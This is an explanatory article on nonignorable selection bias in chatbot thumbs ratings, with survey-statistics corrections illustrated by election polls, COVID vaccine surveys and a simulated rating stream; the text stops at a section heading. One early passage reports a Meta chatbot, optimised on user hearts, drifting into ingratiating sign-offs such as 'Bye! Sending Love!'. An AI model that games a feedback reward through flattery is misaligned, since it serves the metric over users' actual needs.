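# Nonignorable selection in human feedback data and the survey corrections for it

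## How selective rating distorts an estimate

Developers of AI chatbots judge and improve their models partly on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, copied text, and saved conversations. Few users give any. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns. The users who give feedback are seldom a random sample of all users. If they were, their small number would only make estimates less precise. But someone whose question went badly wrong may be more eager to click than someone who got what they came for, and the average rating then describes the users who clicked rather than users as a whole. Statisticians call this selection bias, and they were dealing with it in opinion polls and medical records long before chatbots existed.

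### How feedback reaches a developer

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, catalogued the feedback features of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down and add a comment. If they asked for a second answer, they could mark it as better, worse or the same. By 2024, the interface also sometimes showed two answers side by side for the user to choose between. Of the 526 people surveyed, 76% had used the thumbs, and daily users were somewhat more likely to have done so. About a third of the 78 who had never used any of these features had not known they could. Because Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who give feedback, the 76% is not a reliable estimate for all ChatGPT users.

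Other signals take no effort from the user. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), a study of a scientific research assistant by its makers, had thumbs ratings for fewer than 2% of the assistant's reports and measured success by clicks on links instead. What happens in a conversation can also determine whether anyone studies its log later. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years when a user clicks either thumb. Anthropic keeps chats that its safety classifiers flag for up to two years. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns people who have opted out of training that if they rate an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training.

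Developers use human feedback to estimate what share of answers satisfied people or were safe, and to train reward models, which learn from the feedback to score answers. Those scores then guide the training of the chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did both at Meta with a heart that users can leave on an answer. About 0.1% of answers receive one. Their reward model learned to predict hearts from a million examples, labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for none. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests, and training the chatbot to score higher raised that rate by up to 28%.

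Those results are about hearts, and an answer labelled 0 may still have delighted a user who never leaves one, because the label covers both unhappy users and users who did not respond. Hearts were also more common in certain kinds of exchange, including companionship chats and friendly goodbyes, and under heavy optimisation the chatbot began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

### A worked example

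The population is all N conversations with a given model over a given period. The outcome Y is 1 if the conversation was satisfactory and 0 otherwise (in a safety study, 1 might mean that the model did nothing harmful). The response indicator R is 1 if the user rated the conversation and 0 otherwise, and the response propensity is the probability that R = 1. The developer wants to know q, the share of all conversations with Y = 1. Averaging the ratings gives p, the share of rated conversations with Y = 1.

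Suppose that 80% of 100,000 conversations are satisfactory, and that satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. The 80,000 satisfactory conversations then yield 800 ratings, all thumbs-up, and the 20,000 unsatisfactory ones yield another 800, all thumbs-down. The share of positive ratings is therefore 50%, although 80% of the conversations were satisfactory.

The general rule behind this takes two lines. Write r₁ for the rating rate of satisfied users, r₀ for that of dissatisfied users, and κ for the response ratio r₀/r₁. Satisfied raters make up q × r₁ of the population and dissatisfied raters (1 − q) × r₀. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a positive rating:

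p / (1 − p) = (q × r₁) / ((1 − q) × r₀) = (1/κ) × q / (1 − q)

The odds among rated conversations are the true odds divided by κ. In the example, the true odds are 4 to 1 and κ is 4, so the odds among rated conversations are 1 to 1. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the same relation inverted, as the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which equals κ(1 − q)/q.

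The formula does not contain N. Ten million conversations would produce 160,000 ratings, still half positive. The usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about 2.5 percentage points to a quarter of a point, but the estimate would be just as wrong. A related measure, the data defect correlation, is the correlation between R and Y across the whole population. *Six Statistical Senses* (Craiu, Gong and Meng, 2022) explains that this correlation is zero on average for a random sample.

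Even when κ is fixed, the error in percentage points depends on the share of users who are satisfied. With κ at 4, a model that satisfies 98% of users gets 92% positive ratings, an error of under six points, while one that satisfies 80% gets 50%, an error of thirty points. Changes in κ are more misleading. If a redesigned button draws a few more clicks from satisfied users and κ falls from 4 to 3, the second model's positive share rises from 50% to 57% although the model has not improved.

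κ need not exceed 1. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that draws part of its data from thumbs ratings, cautions that users may be more likely to rate both notably helpful and notably problematic conversations. Because r₁ and r₀ are averages, extra ratings from delighted users can partly offset extra ratings from angry ones, so κ may be near 1 even when selection is strong for both kinds of conversation.

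A reward model is affected most by differences in κ between kinds of answers. If κ is 4 for every kind, all scores are too low by the same amount in log-odds, and better answers still rank above worse ones. But suppose κ is 4 for short answers and only 2 for long ones, because some people who dislike a long answer leave without rating it. Short answers that satisfy 80% of users then score 50%, while long answers that satisfy 70% score 54%. Training therefore pushes the chatbot toward long answers, even though they satisfy fewer users.

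### Three ways for ratings to be missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing. The three kinds of missingness now in textbooks come from that paper. To apply them to feedback, let X be whatever the developer records about every conversation, rated or not, such as its topic, language or account type.

Ratings are missing completely at random if every conversation has the same probability of being rated. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of an online textbook, compares this to a weighing scale whose batteries ran out. A chatbot would come close if it asked for a rating after a randomly chosen one in a hundred conversations and every user it asked gave one. The confusing term "missing at random" applies if the probability depends on X but, given X, not on Y. For example, programmers might rate more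 often than people who want recipes, but satisfied and dissatisfied programmers would be equally likely to rate. If dissatisfied programmers rate more often than satisfied ones, even when their conversations are identical in every recorded respect, the ratings are missing not at random.

The first two kinds count as ignorable selection and the third as nonignorable. Ignorable selection can still bias the raw average, for example if programmers rate more often and also get worse answers. Craiu and colleagues note that the analyst avoids this bias only by including the recorded characteristics in the analysis. For likelihood and Bayesian methods, Rubin also required that the parameters of the missingness process be "distinct" from those under study.

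Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, complain that the vocabulary is used inconsistently. The programmers' ratings, for example, are missing at random under the textbook's definition. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, would call the same ratings missing completely at random, because they let that term also cover dependence on background characteristics. For a rating that is either present or absent, the two definitions agree on where nonignorable selection begins.

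A developer cannot tell from the ratings alone which kind of selection produced them. Of the 100,000 conversations, 800 have a thumbs-up, 800 have a thumbs-down and 98,400 have no rating. Very different combinations of user satisfaction and willingness to rate could produce exactly those counts.

| True share satisfactory | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
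| 20% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 9 |

Morandi and Viswanathan describe the problem as two equations in three unknowns. The counts give the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but the unknowns are q, r₁ and r₀. Recording the topic does not help, because each topic adds two equations and three unknowns.

Molenberghs and colleagues proved a much more general version. Any model in which data are missing not at random, once fitted to the observed data, splits into two factors. The first describes the observed values and the pattern of missingness, and the second describes the missing values given everything observed. Only the first can be checked against the data, so replacing the second with its missing-at-random version leaves the fit exactly the same. For thumbs ratings, that version assumes that within each recorded group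 the unrated conversations went as well as the rated ones. The two models differ only in what they imply about conversations that nobody rated. Statisticians do test one kind of missingness against the other, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if the nonignorable model it uses is correct, which the data cannot confirm.

Without any assumptions, the counts show only that at least 800 conversations were satisfactory and at least 800 were not, so q lies between 0.8% and 99.2%. Narrowing that range requires information from elsewhere. The textbook recommends finding out more about why data are missing, or doing a what-if analysis, which the odds identity makes easy. If κ lies between 2 and 6, for example, q lies between 67% and 86%. An audit sample measures q directly. Judging 1,000 conversations drawn at random, rated or not, gives an unbiased estimate with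 a margin of error of about 2.5 points, provided the judgements are sound.

### Reweighting, and what it takes for granted

Survey statistics has two standard repairs, and both start from groups. Sort the conversations by topic, or by any recorded characteristic, and in group g let N_g be the number of conversations, m_g the number of ratings and y_g the number of positive ones. Post-stratification estimates the positive share within each group and then averages the groups by their share of all conversations:

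q̂ = Σ_g (N_g / N) × (y_g / m_g)

Inverse propensity weighting works rating by rating. Each one counts for one over its estimated response propensity π̂, so that a rating from a group where one conversation in fifty gets rated stands for fifty conversations:

q̂ = (1/N) × Σ Y_i / π̂_i, summed over the rated conversations

If the analyst estimates the propensity as m_g/N_g, the same for everyone in the group, the second formula becomes the first. The methods differ when the propensity comes from a model that uses many characteristics at once, which is useful when grouping people by all of those characteristics would make the groups tiny. Both methods need at least some ratings from every group.

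Now suppose the developer had recorded topics for the 100,000 conversations, and the 1,600 ratings fell as follows.

| Topic | Conversations | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share satisfactory if selection is ignorable within topics | Share satisfactory if κ = 4 within topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 80,000 | 608 | 32 | 95% | 99% |
| Debugging code | 20,000 | 192 | 768 | 20% | 50% |
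| All | 100,000 | 800 | 800 | 80% | 89% |

Users with debugging problems rate six times as often as other users, 4.8% against 0.8%, and are much less satisfied. If rating depends only on topic, selection is ignorable once the topic is known, and post-stratification gives the correct satisfaction rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. This corrects a thirty-point error in the raw average using only a record of topics. The overall κ of 4 is then due entirely to the mix of topics. But if dissatisfied users within each topic also rate at four times the rate of satisfied ones, the same 1,600 ratings come from a model that satisfies 89% of its users. Post-stratification still gives 80%. Inverse propensity weighting does too, because it uses the same propensity for everyone in a topic.

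Weighting can correct for rating propensities that depend on satisfaction if the developer knows those propensities. In the original example, weighting each thumbs-up by 100 and each thumbs-down by 25 recovers the 80,000 satisfied and 20,000 dissatisfied users. But to choose those weights, the developer has to know that satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. That requires a count of the satisfied users who never rated, which is what the developer was trying to estimate.

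In practice, then, post-stratification depends on how good the groups are. Morandi and Viswanathan call ignorability within topics a strong assumption, though a far weaker one than ignorability overall, and they suggest varying the fineness of the topics to see whether the estimate changes. A change is a warning, but stability is poor reassurance, and they grant that it is "a proxy, not a proof". If q were 80% and κ were 4 in every topic, post-stratification would return 50% however narrow the topics were. Narrow topics also contain few ratings. At the example's overall rating rate of 1.6%, a topic with 500 conversations has eight.

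### When the ratings themselves are off

So far every thumbs-up has come from a satisfactory conversation and every thumbs-down from an unsatisfactory one. Real ratings also contain measurement error, which is a gap between what a rating records and the quality it is supposed to measure. This error would exist even if every user rated every answer. Han and colleagues encountered it when dealing with safety. Users tend not to react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request, even one it should refuse, so the model trained on hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data for such cases helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate reward model for safety.

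Researchers can rarely tell how much of an error comes from selection and how much from measurement, because they need judgements of the unrated conversations too. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) includes such judgements for BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta launched in 2022. The chatbot is old and weak by today's standards, but the study's design is still sound. Three crowdworkers judged each sampled message as good or bad, covering 6,207 messages that users had left unrated and 9,637 that they had rated.

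The crowdworkers' verdicts, scaled up to all 2.7 million messages, imply that 82% were good. Of the messages that users rated, 68% were good, but only 48% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The drop from 82% to 68% comes from selection, because users rated 6.8% of the bad messages and 3.3% of the good ones, a κ of about 2. The further drop to 48% occurs because users and crowdworkers disagreed about the same messages. Nearly half of the thumbs-down went to messages that the crowdworkers considered good, and a tenth of the thumbs-up went to ones they considered bad.

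Reweighting corrects little of the second drop. Weighting the ratings to restore good and bad messages to their true proportions, which an ordinary developer could not do, raises the share of thumbs-up from 48% to about 54%, which is still 28 points too low.

The gap also appears in reward models. Xu and colleagues trained one on the users' 94,428 ratings, and it matched the crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. Discarding users whose ratings often contradicted the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, but the test favoured it because crowdworkers had also supplied the answers.

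Calling all of this the users' error assumes that the crowdworkers were right, but they were reading a stranger's conversation, and the user may have known something about the request that they did not. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a similar problem in language models acting as judges. They built synthetic cases with a known correct outcome and compared answers revised with and without the user's feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when the fix was possible only because of the feedback, the judges often failed to recognise it and chose the inferior answer. Scoring an audit sample with such a judge would avoid selection bias but could still rank the two sets of answers in the wrong order.

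## Election polls and vaccine surveys: measuring selection against a known truth

A developer seldom finds out how the unrated conversations went, but pollsters learn how everyone voted because officials count the ballots soon after the last poll. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies counted first vaccine doses while large surveys were asking people whether they had received one. Comparing a survey with the official count shows the survey's error, and a formula published in 2018 converts that error into a measure of selection.

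### The formula for the error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) starts from government statisticians' question of whether a random survey of 1% of the population with a 60% response rate is more trustworthy than a nonrandom dataset covering 80% of the population.

As before, Y is the outcome and R is 1 for units in the data and 0 for the rest. Let f be the fraction of the population in the data. The average outcome in the data is the population average of R × Y divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

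error = mean(RY) / f − mean(Y) = (mean(RY) − f × mean(Y)) / f = Cov(R, Y) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because R is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With σ for the standard deviation of Y and ρ for the data defect correlation, the error becomes

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is algebra, so it holds for any dataset, random or not, provided the recorded values of Y are right.

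The last factor, σ, measures how much the outcome varies. If every conversation were satisfactory, σ would be zero and a single rating would give the true share. For a yes-or-no outcome with true share q, σ is √(q(1 − q)), which is at most 0.5. The middle factor depends on the fraction of the population in the data, not on the number of records, and reaches zero only when the data cover everyone. The first factor, ρ, measures the direction and strength of selection.

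In the example of 100,000 conversations, 1.6% have ratings, so the middle factor is 7.84. 80% of all conversations are satisfactory, so σ is 0.4. The share estimated from the ratings is 50%, an error of −0.3, so ρ = −0.3 / (7.84 × 0.4), or about −0.096.

Meng showed that when both variables are yes-or-no, ρ often cannot get far from zero, so a correlation of that size is not as weak as it looks. Here ρ could range only from −0.255, if only dissatisfied users rated, to 0.064, if only satisfied users did. By contrast, random sampling typically produces a ρ of about 1/√N in either direction, or 0.003 for 100,000 conversations.

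Comparison with a random sample also shows why selection does so much damage in large populations. The error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size is √(N − 1) × ρ. The ratings in the example are 30 standard errors from the truth. With ten million conversations and the same rating habits, they would be 302 standard errors away, because the error would still be thirty points but a random sample would be far more precise. Meng calls this the "Law of Large Populations".

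It also gives an effective sample size. A random sample of m conversations has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the squared error of the data at hand gives

n_eff ≈ σ² / error² = f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the 1,600 ratings, the effective sample size is 0.16/0.09, or about 1.8. Judging two conversations picked at random would, on average, be slightly more accurate. Survey reports often quote a different "effective sample size", developed by the statistician Leslie Kish. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* that Kish's version accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights but not for selection bias.

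In the original question, the middle factor is 0.5 for the dataset covering 80% of the population and about 13 for the survey, so the big dataset is better unless its ρ is more than 26 times the survey's. Size can compensate for a good deal of selection when the data cover most of the population, but this advantage shrinks quickly as coverage falls. Meng calculates that with a ρ of 0.05, data on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400. Thumbs ratings cover at most a percent or two of conversations.

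### The 2016 presidential election

Meng measured ρ for a real poll, the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study. The polling firm YouGov ran this academic survey online with 64,600 respondents, most of whom had volunteered for survey panels. For the main analysis, Meng kept the 35,829 respondents whom public voter files confirmed as voters and compared their stated choices with the official result in each state and Washington, D.C.

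For Hillary Clinton's supporters, the state values of ρ clustered around zero. For Donald Trump's they were almost all negative and averaged about −0.005. (The two sets of values need not mirror each other, because respondents could also be undecided or choose a third candidate.)

The practical effect of a ρ of −0.005 depends on f. Meng guessed that all the polls of the final weeks together had reached at most 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. At 1%, a ρ of −0.005 in a tied race would mean that 0.95% of Trump's voters and 1.05% of everyone else had answered a poll, a response ratio of only 1.1. The pooled polls would have put Trump at 47.5%. Their 2.3 million answers would have been about as accurate as 400 random ones, with a margin of error of five points rather than the 0.06 points given by the usual formula.

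Comparing states also helps check that the polling error came from selection rather than chance. If ρ is the same in every state, errors measured in standard errors should grow with the square root of the number of voters, giving a slope of 0.5 on logarithmic axes. Without selection, the slope should be near zero. Meng estimated slopes of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). The standard 95% intervals contained Trump's true share only in Washington, D.C., Hawaii and Vermont, all of which have small electorates.

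Meng left the data unweighted to study who responds, so these are not the survey's best estimates of the vote. The calculation also assumes that people answered truthfully. Trump voters who took part but hid their choice would have produced a negative ρ as well.

### Three surveys of the same vaccination campaign

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) applied the identity to three online surveys that asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination in the first half of 2021. They used the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses as the truth. All three surveys overestimated vaccine uptake.

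| Survey | How it recruited people | Typical size | Invitees who took part | Error in mid-May 2021 | Worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | By post from a list of addresses, into a standing panel; tablets for people without internet | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points | 142 random people |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with a known phone number or email | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points | 13 random people |
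| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points | 9 random people |

The last column comes from the formula for effective sample size, with σ at its maximum of 0.5. The Axios-Ipsos figure is rough, since a sample of 1,000 can miss by three points through chance alone. Bradley and colleagues' own estimate of the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. Their conclusions held when they allowed for errors of up to 10% in the CDC's count.

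All three surveys weighted their respondents to match the adult population on some characteristics. The Facebook survey weighted mainly on age and gender and left out education. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of the population, and in all three surveys they were less likely to have had a dose, so their underrepresentation explains some of the error. But the Census survey weighted on education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Respondents must still have differed from nonrespondents of the same age, sex, education and race, or else some respondents misreported.

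To separate the effects of recruitment and weighting, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March on age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey did. The estimate rose from 36% to 37%. The CDC figure at the time was 35.2%, and the Facebook survey's was 46%. The choice of weighting variables therefore does not explain most of the gap between the two surveys.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two missed the benchmark. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for adults under 60. In 29 of them, the error was larger than chance would explain, and 24 of those overestimated the rate. The median error was 9.8 points.

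### The reply from the Facebook survey's designers

Two of the Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani, answered an early version of this critique in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agreed that their vaccination estimates were too high but disputed what ρ implies about the survey's quality.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's most basic objection concerns measurement error. Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ by putting the survey's average and the CDC's count into the identity, so any difference between the two affects ρ, even if it has nothing to do with who responded. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfectly random sample in which the interviewer is so intimidating that everyone claims to have had the vaccine. The calculated ρ would be large without any selection. Measurement error can also hide selection. Suppose half the population has had a dose, only those people respond,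 and half of them read the question backwards. The survey would report 50%, and ρ would be zero despite extreme selection.

The surveys did word their questions differently. Two asked people directly whether they had received a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that some unvaccinated people may have found this version easier to answer honestly, but they had no experimental evidence for this.

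In their revised paper of October 2021, Bradley and colleagues accept that a ρ calculated this way is a general index of data quality rather than a true correlation. They maintain that the effective sample size is still valid, because it compares the survey's total error with that of a random sample, whatever caused the error. This is correct, but an analyst can use the effective sample size only to judge how inaccurate the estimate was, not to identify what to repair.

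In the BlenderBot 3 data, users' thumbs ratings fell 34 points short of the crowdworkers' estimate, and selection accounted for only 14 of those points. A ρ calculated from the whole gap would be about 2.4 times the actual correlation between being rated and being good. Persuading more users to rate would leave most of the error in place.

The second objection is that ρ can rise while selection stays the same. Bradley and colleagues found that ρ increased through the spring in both of the larger surveys, and they acknowledge that people's response habits need not have changed. Reinhart and Tibshirani illustrate this with a population of two equal groups. One group responds 2% of the time and the other 0.5%, and members of the second group are half as likely to have had the vaccine. The survey's estimate is then always 1.2 times true uptake, so it is 18% when true uptake is 15%, and 72% when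 true uptake is 60%. The error grows from three points to twelve and ρ nearly triples, although every person's chance of responding stays the same.

The remaining dispute is about the survey's purpose. Its designers wanted to spot rising infections quickly and locally, which requires many responses but not an unbiased national estimate. They showed that the survey ranked states by vaccination rate much more accurately once all adults became eligible. The rank correlation with the CDC's figures reached about 0.8 in early May. In their simulations, a random national sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did in late March, when its ranking was poor, and 15,000 to 20,000 to match it by the summer.

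Bradley and colleagues replied that errors in estimating the level also affect estimates of change, and that both large surveys had significantly overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) later tested this claim in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, with the Facebook data from February to May 2021. The survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the level of vaccination but 10,113 for the change from one week to the next.

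These results conflict less than the argument suggests. In the two-group model, the survey overstates each week's gain by a fifth. This error is small in any one week, so the survey is a good guide to whether vaccination is speeding up or slowing down. But the errors are all in the same direction, so they accumulate. Yang and colleagues found a median error of 0.7 points in the weekly change, which would add up to about ten points over 14 weeks.

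They also found a case where the survey with the smaller ρ had the larger error. The Indian version of the Facebook survey had a median ρ of 0.0040, about half the American figure of 0.0079, but its median error was 39 points, compared with 16 in the United States. The Indian survey reached a much smaller fraction of the population, so the middle factor in the identity was 224 rather than 34. Its 25,000 weekly responses were about as accurate as a random sample of two people.

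### What can be concluded without the truth

Everything so far has relied on an official count. Neither ρ nor the error can be calculated from the sample alone, because every unit in the sample has R = 1 and a correlation requires R to vary.

The least an analyst can do is allow for every possibility. If u is the unknown share of unrated conversations that were satisfactory, then

q = f × p + (1 − f) × u

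In the example, letting u run from 0 to 1 gives the earlier range of 0.8% to 99.2%. These worst-case bounds are 1 − f apart, so collecting more conversations narrows the range only if a larger fraction of users rate. Worst-case bounds are also wide for polls. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, cites a calculation by Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski that allowed for any leaning among the people who had not responded. It raised one poll's error from the reported figure of about 3% to about 49%.

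An assumption about ρ narrows the bounds. The identity becomes an equation for q once the analyst replaces σ with √(q(1 − q)). When half the ratings are positive, the solution is

q = ½ − c / (2√(1 + c²)), where c = ρ√((1 − f)/f)

| Assumed range for ρ | Implied share satisfactory |
|---|---|
| Any possible value | 0.8% to 99.2% |
| −0.20 to 0 | 50% to 92% |
| −0.12 to −0.05 | 68% to 84% |
| −0.005 to 0.005 | 48% to 52% |

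The true share in the example is 80%. The last row uses the magnitude that Meng found for Trump's supporters, and its range excludes 80% by a wide margin. An analyst who took "typical" values of ρ from election polls would be confidently wrong about thumbs ratings, where selection can be much stronger and the fraction in the data is different.

Meng suggested borrowing ρ from a closer case, such as the previous election. If the same kinds of people keep declining the same survey, the last measured ρ should be a reasonable guess for the next survey's ρ.

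### A borrowed correction in 2024

Chooi tried this on the 2024 edition of the same survey, now called the Cooperative Election Study, with 60,000 respondents. Its organisers build the sample by drawing people from census data on American adults and matching each one to the YouGov panel member who most resembles them in characteristics such as gender and race. The sample therefore looked much like the country before any weighting.

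Matching did not remove the bias. The average ρ for Trump was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 among likely voters. Kamala Harris's supporters were slightly overrepresented among likely voters, with a ρ of 0.0013. Because the survey reached a similar fraction of voters in every state, its effective sample size hardly varied between states. For estimating Trump's share, Pennsylvania's 2,503 respondents were as informative as a random sample of 18, and Wyoming's 88 were as informative as a random sample of 17. Chooi calculates that an effective size of 1,000 in Pennsylvania alone would have required about 130,000 respondents, more than twice the size of the national survey.

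Chooi corrected the estimates using the average ρ from the 2016 survey, f estimated from 2016 turnout and the number of eligible voters in 2024, and σ from the new poll. Chooi multiplied the three to predict the error for each state, then subtracted that error from the raw share.

The correction cut the typical (root-mean-square) error in Trump's state shares from 13 points to 5. Weighting the survey using the actual 2024 results, which nobody can do before an election, left an error of 9 points.

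Part of the original 13-point error came from counting respondents who were unsure, would not vote or preferred someone else, rather than from who responded. They made up 13.2% of the raw data, and including them lowers a candidate's share relative to the official result. Restricting the data to likely voters still left an error of 11 points, and Trump's share remained too low even when Chooi assigned every unsure respondent to him.

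The correction's success also depended on ρ barely changing between the two elections. Meng's average for 2016 was −0.0045, almost exactly the 2024 value for all respondents. For likely voters, the 2024 value was −0.0030, so a correction based on the 2016 average would have been 50% too large. Chooi warns that the correction may work less well if ρ shifts or the survey changes its sampling. It has been tested only once so far, after the result was known, on two elections with the same Republican candidate.

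### From one model release to the next

A chatbot developer could try something similar. Suppose an audit sample shows that the current model satisfies 80% of users, so the developer knows that ρ is −0.096. The next release satisfies 90%, while satisfied users still rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%.

The 100,000 conversations now produce 900 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, so 69% of ratings are positive. As in the vaccine surveys, the raw ratings move in the right direction but by the wrong amount. They show a gain of 19 points when the true gain was 10.

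The value of ρ has changed too. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals the difference between the two rating rates, r₁ − r₀, multiplied by σ/√(f(1 − f)). The difference is still −3 points, but σ has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3 and f from 1.6% to 1.3%, so the new ρ is about −0.079. If the developer keeps using −0.096 and solves the identity for q, the estimate for the new release is 92%, which is two points too high but much closer than 69%.

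Chooi's shortcut of taking σ from the sample would fail badly with these ratings, giving an estimate of 108%. It does little harm in elections, where shares are usually near one half and an error of a few points barely changes σ.

The response ratio κ carries over better when people's habits are stable but quality is changing. It is 4 for both releases, and multiplying the new odds of 900 to 400 by 4 gives 9 to 1, or exactly 90%.

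A correction that uses an old κ or ρ can be wrong if rating habits have changed. For example, the redesigned button lowers κ from 4 to 3 and raises the positive share to 57% without any change in the model. A developer still using the old κ would estimate that 84% of conversations were satisfactory, and one using the old ρ would estimate 83%. In both cases the model would seem to have improved by three or four points, and nothing in the ratings would reveal the error.

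## A simulated stream of thumbs ratings: reweighting by topic

Borrowing an old κ or ρ requires at least one past measurement of the true satisfaction rate, and many developers have never made one. Morandi and Viswanathan, of Cisco, argue that these developers can still estimate the rate by sorting conversations into topics and adding some rough knowledge of how users treat the thumbs buttons. In a May 2026 paper, they tested this on conversations already labeled for quality. They hid the labels, simulated users who rate selectively, and compared seven ways of estimating the true rate.

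### Building the stream

The conversations come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts. Each prompt has answers from four language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 10. Morandi and Viswanathan drew 5,000 prompts at random and treated each of the 20,000 answers as a separate conversation. They counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored 7 or higher, which made the true share of satisfactory answers 62.5%. GPT-4's scores have biases, including some related to answer length, but the test only requires a known figure to recover.

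To find topics, Morandi and Viswanathan used a text encoder to convert each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. The UMAP algorithm compressed each list to five numbers, and a second algorithm, HDBSCAN, found 18 dense clusters, covering subjects such as coding help, factual questions and creative writing. They dropped the roughly 49% of conversations that fell outside every cluster, leaving 10,232. All four answers to a prompt go into the same cluster, so the topics describe what users asked for, and each topic contains both good and bad answers.

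For each topic, the simulator then drew a rating rate for satisfied users, between 2% and 12%, and a multiplier κ, between 1 and 10 with a median of about 3.2. Dissatisfied users rated at κ times the satisfied users' rate. Everyone who rated clicked the thumb that matched their satisfaction, so the simulation contains selection but no measurement error.

In the resulting stream, 16.7% of conversations had a rating and 26.2% of the ratings were positive, 36 points below the true share. By the odds identity, that gap corresponds to an overall κ of 4.7.

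### How much the topics correct

One of the two classical estimators in the comparison is inverse propensity weighting. Here the propensity in each topic is estimated as the share of its conversations that have a rating, which makes the method identical to post-stratification by topic. Its estimate of 37.9% removes about a third of the error in the raw ratings.

Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation with different upper limits on κ.

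| Highest κ allowed | Conversations rated | Error of the raw ratings | Error after reweighting by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 9.8% | 18.0 points | 11.8 points |
| 10 | 16.7% | 36.3 points | 24.6 points |
| 30 | 22.4% | 43.0 points | 31.2 points |

(The two highest settings are somewhat milder than they look. A topic where satisfied users rate 12% of the time and κ is 30 would need dissatisfied users to rate 360% of the time, so the simulator has to cap the rate at 100%.)

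In the first row, selection depends only on topic, so post-stratification should work, and it does. But it had little to correct, because the simulator set each topic's rating rate independently of its quality, so heavily rated topics were no worse than others on average. With about 750 ratings, chance typically produces an error of nearly two points, so the error of only 0.2 points is partly luck. The method helps more when the most heavily rated topics are also the worst, as in the earlier example of everyday questions and debugging.

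When satisfaction affects who rates, reweighting removes only part of the error. Suppose two topics each have 1,600 conversations, 1,000 of them satisfactory, and satisfied users rate 7% of the time in both. In the first topic κ is 1, so the ratings are 70 thumbs-up and 42 thumbs-down, and the positive share is the correct 62.5%. In the second κ is 10, so the ratings are 70 thumbs-up and 420 thumbs-down, and the positive share is 14%.

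Pooling all the ratings gives an estimate of 23%, because four-fifths of them come from the second topic. Post-stratification weights the topics equally, because they are the same size, and raises the estimate to 38%. The remaining error is within the second topic, where the estimate is still 14%. The pooled and post-stratified estimates happen to be close to the full simulation's 26.2% and 37.9%.

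Finer topics would not have solved this, because even a single prompt can have both good and bad answers.

### Two counts and three unknowns in every topic

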